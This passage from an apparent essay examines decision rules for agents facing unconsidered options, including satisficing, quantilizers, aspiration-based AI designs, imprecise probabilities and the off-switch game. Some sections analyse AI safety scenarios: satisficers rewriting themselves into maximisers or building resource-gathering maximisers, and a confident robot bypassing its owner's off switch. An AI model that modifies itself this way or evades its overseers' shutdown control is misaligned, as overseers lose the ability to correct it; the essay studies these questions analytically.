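Suppose a familiar action is worth 50 and can't surprise the agent. An unfamiliar one has a 10% chance of surprising it with something inexplicable, and is worth 40 otherwise. The agent should choose the unfamiliar action if v* is above 140. That threshold rises to 240 if the chance of a surprise is 5%, and to 1,040 if it is 1%. The choice therefore depends heavily on v* and the chance of a surprise, and the agent has to guess both.

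Unlike the value of information, the formula depends on how bad the known options are. If the familiar action is worth −1000 and the unfamiliar one −1010, a 10% chance of a surprise makes the unfamiliar one better if v* is above −910. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø similarly note that novelty becomes attractive only when the known possibilities offer a low expected payoff. But v* has to be on the same scale as the other utilities. Setting it to zero by default would make the agent's behaviour depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point.

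In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has a fixed set of actions but may reach a state it had never considered. After reaching such a state, the agent values it at the average of its estimates for the states it already knows, then revises that value as it learns. Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy, approaches zero as the number of episodes grows.

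The average, though called "noninformative", depends on how the designer divides up the known states. If three known states are worth 10, 20 and 90, a new state starts at 40. If the designer splits the state worth 10 into three states worth 10 each, a new state starts at 28, although nothing about the world has changed.

The proof also needs two strong assumptions. The "homeland condition" requires that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. The learning method works only if its estimates are at least as high as the true values, and this condition ensures that the average is high enough. But it mostly excludes the case in which exploring would be most valuable. The proof also assumes that every action has some minimum chance of leading to every state. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps and an allowed failure probability of 3%, this minimum is about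 0.46% per step. The agent will then probably reach every state within 100 episodes without looking for any of them. The result therefore applies to recovering from a surprise and doesn't help an agent decide whether to look for one.

### Looking more closely at a known option

Sometimes the missing option is a more specific version of one the agent already has. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. At first they consider only dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it that way and both be satisfied.

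London and Mohseni prove that examining one's best option in this way has a positive expected value if it costs nothing. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 60 because she expects it to consist of two equally likely versions, worth 80 and 40. If she can tell them apart and choose between them, she gets 80 instead of an average of 60. If each examination has a cost and the expected gains keep shrinking, she should stop when the next gain is smaller than the cost. With gains of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 and a cost of 4 each time, she should examine the option three times, for a net gain of 23.

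The theorem requires the agent to think that the versions might differ in value. It also assumes a reflection principle, under which the current value of an option equals the value the agent expects it to have after closer examination. This assumption is reasonable for an agent with well-calibrated estimates but fails for one that hasn't corrected its estimates for the optimizer's curse.

They suggest that the same approach can cover new actions if the agent's list includes a catch-all entry for everything it hasn't considered. Discovering a new action then counts as examining the catch-all more closely. But the theorem is about examining the agent's best option, which the catch-all may not be. The agent also needs more than an average value for the catch-all. Suppose the best known option is worth 60 and the catch-all is worth 20 on average. If the catch-all is equally likely to be worth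 50 or −10, examining it gains nothing, because the known option is better either way. If it is equally likely to be worth 120 or −80, the average is the same, but examining it has a 50% chance of gaining 60. The agent would therefore need a probability distribution over the values of actions it hasn't thought of, which it lacked to begin with.

### Do the numbers have any basis?

The discovery probability, D, sometimes has a good basis. In Halpern, Rong and Saxena's example of learning to fly a helicopter, a designer can divide the possible control settings into a finite set and have the program test them at random. The designer then knows that D is constant, although its size depends on how many settings are useful. For a search through possible proofs or plans, D is the agent's subjective guess.

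It is harder to find a basis for v*. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call it the agent's "best guess" and give no method for choosing it. They let the agent revise the probability of a surprise after each observation, but not v*. In their own examples, the tribe would benefit from learning that the sun rises anyway, but a surprise leaves the governor worse off. If he weights each period at 90% of the one before, never offering a bounty is worth −20 in total, while offering it, being surprised and then cancelling it is worth −23.

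If an agent faces many similar problems, its designer could estimate both the probability of discovering an unknown action and the value of the discovery. The designer would hide some known actions from the agent, count how many attempts it needs to find them, and measure how much its results improve when it does. The estimates might still be poor for actions that nobody has thought of, since the designer can only hide known actions, which may be unusually easy to find.

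Some decisions don't require a good estimate of v*. In the example with options at −1000 and −1010, the agent should take the chance of a surprise for any v* above −910, so a very rough guess may be enough. With options at 50 and 40, the same chance is worth taking if v* is 150 but not if it is 130, and the agent may have no evidence that favours either figure. Some philosophers take such ignorance as a reason to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

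## Accepting the first option that is good enough

An agent that can't put a value on options it hasn't found may still recognise a good one when it finds it. It could set a threshold, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed this as a more realistic account of how people choose, because he saw no evidence that they do the calculations that expected utility theory requires in complex situations. Economists now call the procedure satisficing and the threshold an aspiration level.

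### Searching without a full list

Simon gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers often arrive one after another, so the seller may have to accept or refuse an offer of $16,000 before anyone offers more. This was Simon's reply to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory.

The procedure can also save a great deal of work. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 continuations. Simon looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, not for the best move, and found that he could analyze two middle-game positions by examining fewer than 100 continuations in each.

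If an option has several aspects, the agent can set an acceptable level for each. A job might be acceptable if its salary, climate and prestige all reach their levels, and the agent never has to decide how much salary would make up for bad weather. This is close to pjeby's view that people try to keep many things within tolerable limits. A commenter under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* replied that such an agent could be turned into a maximiser by setting its utility to minus the amount by which it exceeds its tolerances. pjeby objected that excesses of different kinds are not interchangeable. The conversion requires someone to set exchange rates between them, which Simon's rule avoids. It also gives every tolerable option a utility of zero, so the agent needs another rule to choose among them. Asked what people do in that case, pjeby said that they take whatever occurs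 to them first, which is essentially Simon's rule.

pjeby also claimed that a tolerance-based agent can hunt for alternatives until it finds a satisfactory one, without knowing whether it has all the options. (He made an exception for an agent that can't tolerate not knowing them all.) This is right, since comparing an option with a threshold requires no information about other options. A maximiser doesn't need a complete list either if it knows the distribution of what it might find, as Pandora does. Satisficing removes the need for that distribution, but the agent still needs a way to come up with options and a threshold to judge them by.

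### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose finds are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and each search costs 2. An agent with an aspiration level of L needs 100/(100 − L) searches on average and ends up with an option worth (100 + L)/2 on average:

| Aspiration level | Average number of searches | Average value of the accepted option | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
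| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 110 | never stops | none | unlimited loss |

The best level is 80, which is the reservation value of a maximiser that knows the distribution and the search cost, so at that level the two agents behave identically. A level of 70 loses only 1.7, while a level of 90 loses 5, and a level slightly above the value of any possible option is disastrous. In a problem like this, an agent that is unsure of the right level should therefore lean towards a low one.

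The right level also changes with the problem. If a search costs 8, the best level is 60, and an agent that keeps its level at 80 nets 50 instead of 60. A satisficing agent therefore needs information to set its level rather than to make the choice. In an appendix, Simon derived the seller's best acceptance price for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. He noted that this calculation needs virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without that information would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

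A threshold can also come from a need. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive. It should look for a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time, however good the other grounds are. Because this threshold doesn't depend on the options, the animal can use it to learn that none of them is good enough, but not whether a better ground exists.

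Satisficing can find the best option if the agent knows roughly how well the two best options pay, even if it doesn't know which options they are. If one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, a gambler who looks for a machine that pays out more than 50% of the time will accept only the better one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* likewise sets the level halfway between the two best options. With this knowledge, the gambler's total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine can stay finite, whereas without it the shortfall must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays.

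### Lowering the level or widening the search

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This lets an agent that starts with an impossible level eventually accept an option. Suppose the agent in the example above starts at 110, lowers its level by 10 after each failed search and, like the house seller, can't go back to an offer it has refused. The first two searches always fail, the third succeeds 10% of the time, the fourth 20% of the time, and so on. Working backwards from the twelfth search, when the agent will take anything, gives an average net result of 70.4.

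Adjusting the level can also do harm. If the agent starts at 80, lowering the level after each failure reduces its net result from 80 to 74.3. Each search at that level has only a one-in-five chance of success, so a few failures are normal, but the agent treats them as evidence that the level is too high.

*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) uses a formula that adjusts the level in both directions:

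a(t + 1) = α × ΔP(t) + (1 − α) × a(t).

Here a(t) is the improvement in performance that a manager currently demands, ΔP(t) is the latest change in performance, and α is the speed of adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5 and the manager demands an improvement of 4, but performance falls by 6. The demanded improvement becomes 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the manager will now accept a decline of 1. After a long run of bad results, the manager may regard further decline as normal.

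Reinhard Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1998) describes how an agent can adjust its aspiration levels for several goals that have no common scale. The agent raises the level for one goal at a time, starting with the most urgent, as long as the resulting combination of levels is feasible. If its current combination turns out to be infeasible, it lowers the level for one particular goal.

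An agent that keeps lowering its level will eventually accept something, so this method is poor at detecting unacceptable options. If every find in the example were worth 1000 less, the agent would end up calling an option worth −950 satisfactory. Simon's other remedy is to keep the level fixed and consider more options. He calls an agent more persistent the more it relies on this remedy. He also reports giving students and friends a problem in which they could make a very large profit or be ruined, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

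Simon says that we could determine how persistent an agent should be if we could measure the payoff and the cost of discovering options in the same units, but that agents generally don't know these costs. He is right that a maximiser can't do the calculation without them. But a satisficer that lowers its aspiration level by 10 after each failure, rather than by 1, implicitly makes an assumption about these costs too.

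### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Some AI safety researchers hoped that satisficing would make a powerful machine less dangerous. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips might use everything it can reach to make more, whereas one content with nine might stop. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this hope is misplaced if the machine can rewrite itself. His satisficer looks for any action that gives it an expected utility of at least some target:

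1. A maximiser of a given utility always makes the choice with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. So the expected utility of having a maximiser around is at least as high as that of having a satisficer around (unless others punish maximisers).
3. If the satisficer has any strategy that reaches its target, turning itself into a maximiser also reaches the target.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while rewriting itself may be simple, so the satisficer may well choose to rewrite itself.

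In the comments, a user named BruceyB gave a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9, which raises her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself.

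One reply is that Sally could get the same result by choosing a strategy for the whole show and sticking to it. She would refuse the 9 because her strategy requires her to, and she would remain a satisficer in other situations where several strategies reach her target. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its target would bother to change. Armstrong's argument shows only that changing is one of the actions it would accept. Whether it changes depends on how it chooses among satisfactory actions. Under Simon's rule, that depends on the order in which the agent examines them, and an agent that tries simple ideas first might consider self-modification early.

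Other replies change the definition of a satisficer. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility, the agent would reject that gamble and make nine. Armstrong points out that this second agent is a maximiser with bounded utility. It might keep recounting its paperclips, since it can always become a little more certain that it has nine.

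An upper limit on the target answers the objection better. If Sally's target is an expectation between 8.4 and 8.6, remaining a satisficer gives her 8.5, while becoming a maximiser gives her 9, which is above the limit. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong accepts that an agent with both a lower and an upper limit need not become a maximiser. It could still build a separate maximiser. A commenter under his earlier post thought this was the more serious problem, because such a machine might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had met its target.

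One way to try to make a satisficer more reliable is to require that its expected utility never fall below the target. A reply to Armstrong's post was that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, so that it could not learn anything that lowered its expected utility. For example, suppose the target is 70, the agent's best option has an expected utility of 75, and its only other option is worth exactly 65. A free test will show whether the first option is worth 90 or 60, which are equally likely. A maximiser would run the test and expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 65 = 77.5. The satisficer would refuse, because half the time the test would leave it with 65, which is below the target.

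This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* adds that information never has negative value for an agent that can rewrite itself before receiving it, because the agent could make itself ignore the information. An agent without that ability might prefer not to know. The simplest remedy is to apply the target to the whole plan, judged from the start. Testing and then choosing has an expected utility of 77.5, which is above the target of 70, so the agent can run the test.

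### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimises without using a fixed threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the design in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, say, in proportion to their base probabilities.

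The top 10% has a total base probability of 0.1, so picking from it multiplies the probability of any action by at most 10. If actions have harms that the utility function omits, their expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. Suppose one in a million of a human trader's strategies would crash the stock market. If crashing the market were the most profitable thing to do, a maximiser would always pick such a strategy, while a quantilizer copying that trader would pick one at most once in 100,000 times.

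The same limit applies to MIRI's answer to Armstrong's objection, which is that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection depends on that distribution, since an agent that imitates people who build maximisers may build one too. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes three choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

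A quantilizer doesn't need a complete list of actions, because it can rank a sample from the base distribution. If it draws ten actions and takes the top 10%, it takes the best of the ten. Commenters on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* compared quantilizers with the Best-of-N method for language models. The comparison is apt, because Best-of-N also makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. They also compared quantilizers with the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training on human feedback.

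Quantilizing is riskier than plain imitation, and the extra risk is not always worth taking. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions do substantially better than the average action. If only very rare actions do much better, the agent would have to optimise so hard to reach them that the limit on harm would offer little protection.

A quantilizer cannot detect when all its options are unacceptable, because its threshold is a rank and every list has a top 10%. If the values of its actions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, it gets 95 on average. If every value drops by 1000, it chooses in the same way and gets −905. It also ignores the penalty for searching. When each draw reduces the payoff by 2, taking the best of ten yields 70.9 on average, compared with 80 for the best stopping rule.

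### Agents that aim for a target

Simon's agent accepts any option that gives at least a certain amount, but a designer can also ask for a result within a range. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a project on such agents, whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and three co-authors developed the idea in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). Their agent can have targets for several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money. The agent's expected totals must fall within that set.

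With one quantity and an exact target, the method works roughly as follows:

1. For each state and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve.
2. It picks an action by any method its designer likes. If the target lies within that action's range, it can simply take the action.
3. If the target lies outside the range, the agent moves the target for that action just far enough to fit. It then randomises between this action and one that errs in the other direction, so that the average is right.
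4. After acting, it sees which state it has reached and sets a new target there.

Suppose the target is 70 and the agent picks an action with a range of 40 to 100. The action leads with equal probability to a good state, with a range of 60 to 120, or a bad one, with a range of 20 to 80. The original target was the midpoint of its range, so the new target is the midpoint of the new range, which is 90 in the good state and 50 in the bad one. These average 70. Bad news lowers the target without making the plan a failure, so the agent has no reason to avoid finding out which state it is in.

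The agent gives something up, since it could have had as much as 100. In return, the designer can choose actions in step 2 for their safety. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default behaviour, or avoiding states from which a malfunctioning agent could cause a lot of disorder. They warn against maximising these safety measures, because that could bring back the problems the measures are meant to avoid. Choosing partly at random is also appealing because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

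An agent that only has to meet its target on average can still do badly. If the target is ten pieces of fruit, it could buy twenty half the time and none the other half. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent also prefer actions that keep the variation in the total low.

This design requires far more knowledge than Simon's. The agent needs a model with every state, every action it may use and the probability of each result. If the model is correct but leaves out some actions, the agent can still guarantee any target that is feasible with the remaining actions, but it may wrongly conclude that a more ambitious target is infeasible.

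The guarantee holds only for feasible targets. If the target is 110 and the range is 0 to 100, the agent can discover before it acts that the target is infeasible, whereas a satisficer that didn't know the range could search forever. But the algorithm starts from a feasible point within the target set, and here no such point exists, so the designer must add a rule, such as moving to the nearest feasible total or stopping.

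In their numerical experiments, Dima and colleagues tested only how much calculation the method needs. On randomly generated problems with two actions and two possible results at each step, the number of trial policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities with targets. This suggests that the method can be efficient, but it is not evidence that the resulting agents are safer. They also report preliminary results suggesting that an agent with a single target could learn the ranges by trial and error.

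### Adopting a plan until a better one turns up

The philosopher John Pollock gave another argument in *Plans and Decisions* (2004) that looking for the best option is the wrong goal. Agents often have to choose actions in groups, because an action's value can depend on the plan it belongs to. Buying paint, for example, is pointless unless one also paints something. Plans can be arbitrarily long and complicated, so an agent can't survey them all, and it can often improve a plan by adding to it. Pollock argued that no definition of an optimal plan would make finding one a sensible aim.

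In his alternative, called locally global planning, the agent keeps a master plan that combines everything it currently intends to do. When it comes up with a smaller plan, it checks whether adding that plan, and dropping whatever conflicts with it, would raise the expected utility of the master plan. If so, it adopts the change provisionally and keeps looking for improvements. The agent never has to decide that a plan is good enough to stop looking, so it needs no aspiration level.

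This comparison also lets the agent keep its present plan when all the proposals are bad. But if that plan is worth −1000, the agent will adopt one worth −900, as a maximiser would.

Provisional adoption works best while the agent can still change its mind. Simon's seller can revise a plan to sell next month, but once they have accepted $16,000 they can't take a later offer of $25,000. So before accepting, they need a reason to stop looking, and Pollock's rule doesn't give them one. A reservation value would, if they knew enough about future offers to calculate it. Otherwise they still have to choose an aspiration level.

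## An agent with a range of probabilities

A house seller with an aspiration level doesn't have to estimate how likely each future offer is. An agent can also keep using probabilities but give a range when it can't settle on a single number. For example, it might put the chance of rain between 20% and 50% rather than at 40%. Philosophers call these probabilities imprecise. The agent has a set of probability functions, and each one gives every option an expected utility, so each option has a range of expected utilities.

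In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele follow the philosopher Isaac Levi in picturing the agent's set of probability functions as a committee. The members have the same utilities but different probability functions, and they have to act as a group.

### Three ways to choose

In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 70 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 100 otherwise. Suppose there is also a raincoat, worth 48 in rain and 78 otherwise. The expected utilities for three chances of rain are:

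| Option | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave it at home | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Wear the raincoat | 72 | 69 | 63 |

Three rules for choosing give different results here:

- Under the worst-case rule, or gamma-maximin, the agent picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It takes the umbrella, because 70 is more than 63 or 50.
- Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, the agent may choose any option that is best under at least one function in the set. It may take the umbrella or leave it, but the raincoat is never best.
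- Under maximality, the agent may choose any option that no other option beats under every function. All three survive. The umbrella is worse than the raincoat at 20%, and leaving it at home is worse than the raincoat at 50%.

The worst-case rule selects one option unless there is a tie. The other two rules can allow several options, so a programmer who uses either rule needs a further one to pick among them. If leaving the umbrella became worth 1 more in any weather, that would break an ordinary tie, but here the agent could still choose either to take the umbrella or to leave it.

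An agent may have to reject an option even when its interval overlaps with another's. The original version of leaving the umbrella is worth between 50 and 80, and the improved version between 51 and 81. The improved version is better under every function, so all three rules exclude the original. The agent therefore has to compare options under each function, much as the driver whose two routes shared a bridge had to know how their delays were related.

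### Paying not to look

Let Y be a statement about which the agent knows nothing, so that its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A bet costs 40 and pays 100 if a fair coin, independent of Y, lands heads and Y is true, or lands tails and Y is false. If Y has probability p, the chance of winning is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. The bet's expected net value is therefore 10 under every probability function.

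Suppose the agent can see the coin before deciding whether to bet. After heads it wins only if Y is true, and after tails only if Y is false. Either way, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth between −40 and 60. A worst-case agent would decline and get 0. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 not to see the coin.

Philosophers call this widening dilation. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described a similar decision in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. Bradley and Steele give a more concrete example. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an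 urn, and a marble is drawn from it. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1 before the agent learns which urn was selected, and anything from −1 to 3 afterwards.

The theorem that free information never hurts on average still applies to each member of the committee. A member who is certain of Y would bet only after heads, so looking is worth 30 to that member. But no member controls what the committee will do after the coin lands. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who would most like to remain untied, hear the sirens and stay on board. He knows that he would jump, so he has himself tied to the mast. The agent likewise predicts its later choice and takes it as given, which is called sophisticated choice.

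Maximality gives a milder result. After the coin lands, the agent may either bet or decline, so it can't predict what it will do. Bradley and Steele prove that looking is then always permissible:

1. Take any one function in the set. After each observation, whatever is best under that function is among the choices the agent may make.
2. The agent might therefore end up choosing as that function recommends every time. By the theorem for ordinary maximisers, this is worth at least as much under that function as not looking.
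3. So not looking can't be better than every way in which looking might turn out. This is true for every function, so the agent may always look.

The agent may also pay not to look, and it may pay more than the bet it is protecting is worth. For the member who is certain of Y, the bet is worth 10, and looking is worth 30, 10, 0 or −20, depending on what the committee does after heads and after tails. Paying 25 not to look and then betting is worth −15. The agent may do this because −15 is above −20.

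Bradley and Steele accept that imprecise agents may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence. They require only that avoiding it never be the only permissible choice, and they argue that no plausible rule for such agents does better. This requirement may be enough for a theory of what rationality allows, but it is a weak safeguard for a program, which might still avoid free evidence every time it is permitted to.

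### Risk-weighted utility

An agent with exact probabilities can refuse free information too, if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the risk-weighted theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here the utilities run from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

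*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) applies this to a raffle with 100 tickets. Lottery A pays $1,000 whichever ticket the agent holds. Lottery B pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. If utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², A is worth 1,000 and B is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent takes A.

But suppose the agent first finds out whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, B is worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, so the agent switches to B. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore has the same results as taking B, and the agent would pay up to about $9.90 to avoid it. B has an expected value of $1,090, so an ordinary maximiser would choose it from the start, and finding out would not change that choice.

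In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Here the news misleads the holder of ticket 1, who switches to B and gets nothing. The chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk for an ordinary maximiser, but it may not for an agent that weights bad outcomes more heavily.

### Choosing the whole plan in advance

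Both refusals depend on the agent deciding again after it has seen the evidence. It could instead choose a complete plan at the start and follow it, which philosophers call resolute choice. If it looks at the coin, it has four plans:

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the coin shows | 10 | 10 |
| Bet only after heads | −20 | 30 |
| Bet only after tails | −20 | 30 |
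| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case agent would plan to bet whichever way the coin lands. Looking at the coin then does no harm, so the agent has no reason to pay to avoid looking. In the raffle, the cautious agent would similarly plan to take A whatever it learned. Maximality also gives a better result when the agent applies it to plans. It rules out never betting, which is worth 10 less than always betting under every probability function. An agent that decides afresh after the coin lands, however, may decline every time.

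Campbell-Moore and Salow grant that resolute choice restores the value of free evidence, but say it does so "somewhat trivially", because an agent can always plan to ignore what it learns. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gets a stronger result by comparing one source of evidence with another. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has the same four plans for responding to a forecast whether it is right 70% of the time or always, but only the perfect forecast lets them carry the umbrella on exactly the days when it rains. Ye proves that more informative evidence always makes more ways of matching actions to the facts available, so an agent should prefer it when it is free. This holds for risk-weighted agents too, if they are certain to follow the plan that was best at the start.

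That condition is hard to meet. When the coin lands heads, the worst-case agent has to take a bet that could be worth −40, even though its own rule now favors declining. A designer could make the agent store the plan and carry it out without reconsidering. This works for a coin and two choices, but in a long task something may happen that the plan didn't anticipate, and the agent would then need to reconsider.

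### When few options can be compared

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that imprecision has much more drastic consequences for people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the distant future. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, one needs reason to think that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
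2. If one's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, one has no such reason. Any single number would be arbitrary, and the ranges are too wide to compare.
3. Because there are so many possible consequences that nobody has thought of, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action to any other. Honesty or compassion can still guide us, so it doesn't follow that nothing matters. He also doesn't think that the same difficulty arises in much simpler problems.

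One objection is that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. This seems right, and it explains why two options can be impossible to compare rather than tied. It is harder to accept that we know so little about the far future that almost everything is permissible. Critics see this result as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities or maximality, while DiGiovanni thinks it reflects how much knowledge impartial altruism requires.

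Another reply is to add a third action. Suppose one option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. If the probability of X could be anything from below 1% to above 99%, neither gamble beats the certain life under every probability function. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it beats saving one.

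The same thing happens to the raincoat. An agent that takes the umbrella with probability 70%, and otherwise leaves it at home, expects exactly 1 more than it would with the raincoat, whatever the chance of rain. In general, if an option is not best under any function, some random mixture of the others beats it under all of them. The proof needs some technical conditions, such as a finite list of options and a convex set of functions. The reply therefore recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one function, such as one's best guess.

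This refutes the claim that no action is ever preferable to another if some real action is never best, but such an action is hard to find. The reply's proponent gave the example of a $5 donation, arguing that reflection could never show it to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, but conceded that this test fails because the three donations might be equally good. It is also odd to prefer a mixture, because once the coin has landed, the agent has one of the two gambles and no longer has a reason to prefer that gamble to the certain life.

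The reply also doesn't rank two actions that are each best under some function, so it leaves the hardest comparisons unresolved. An agent that uses a different function for each of these choices can make itself worse off. It could switch from taking the umbrella to leaving it at home, and then switch to taking an umbrella worth 69. Each swap is permissible on its own, but the agent ends up 1 worse off under every function.

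### Is a wide interval a reason to inquire?

Suppose the coin has landed heads, and the agent can pay 10 to find out whether Y is true before it bets. If Y has probability p, finding out is worth 60p − 10, betting without finding out is worth 100p − 40, and declining to bet is worth 0.

If p can be anywhere from 0 to 1, a worst-case agent declines the bet without finding out whether Y is true, because any fee, however small, would be wasted if Y were false. The other two rules allow any of the three actions, since each is best for some p. Paying the fee is best for every p between 30% and 60%, so all three rules require the agent to inquire if p is limited to that range. Narrowing the range of p reduces the width of the bet's interval from 100 to 30, yet makes the case for inquiry much clearer.

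A wide interval isn't a reliable reason to hold back either. The worst-case agent declines here because declining is worth 0, while the bet could be worth as little as −40. If declining were worth −50, the agent would bet blind, even though the bet's interval would be just as wide.

The agent should instead work out, for each probability function in its set, whether inquiring is worth more than acting or declining immediately. If the functions all agree, the agent can decide without settling on one probability. If they disagree, the designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be or which function to treat as its best guess, and the width of the interval doesn't determine that choice.

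## An assistant that can ask a person

An agent that doesn't know what someone wants can ask them. The answer is an observation, so the agent can estimate its value the same way it would for a forecast. But the person may answer wrongly or may not know what the agent knows, and answering takes time they could spend on other things.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small version of this problem. A robot that aims to maximise its owner's utility is considering an action, but doesn't know the action's utility to the owner, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a utility of 0), or tell the owner what it intends to do and wait for the owner to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

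If the owner always judges correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, the robot gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of perfect information for a choice between two options, so it is never negative and the normal formula applies. Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 4, the action has a 40% chance of being harmful, and waiting raises the expected payoff by about 1.15. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance of harm is 2.3% and waiting adds only about 0.004. Both robots have a reason to leave the off switch working, but the more confident one would bypass its owner if waiting lowered the payoff by as little as 0.01.

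The argument requires the owner's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than both. Real owners are somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible owner who lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). When β is 1, this owner approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 4 about 98% of the time, so most mistakes concern things that matter little. The last column of the table is for a different kind of owner, who is wrong equally often whatever the stakes:

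| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting, perfect owner | Gain from waiting, owner with β = 1 | Highest constant error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 | 0.4% |

A robot should tolerate a lot of human error when it is unsure what it is supposed to do, but almost none when it is confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong, so the car shouldn't give the child an off switch.

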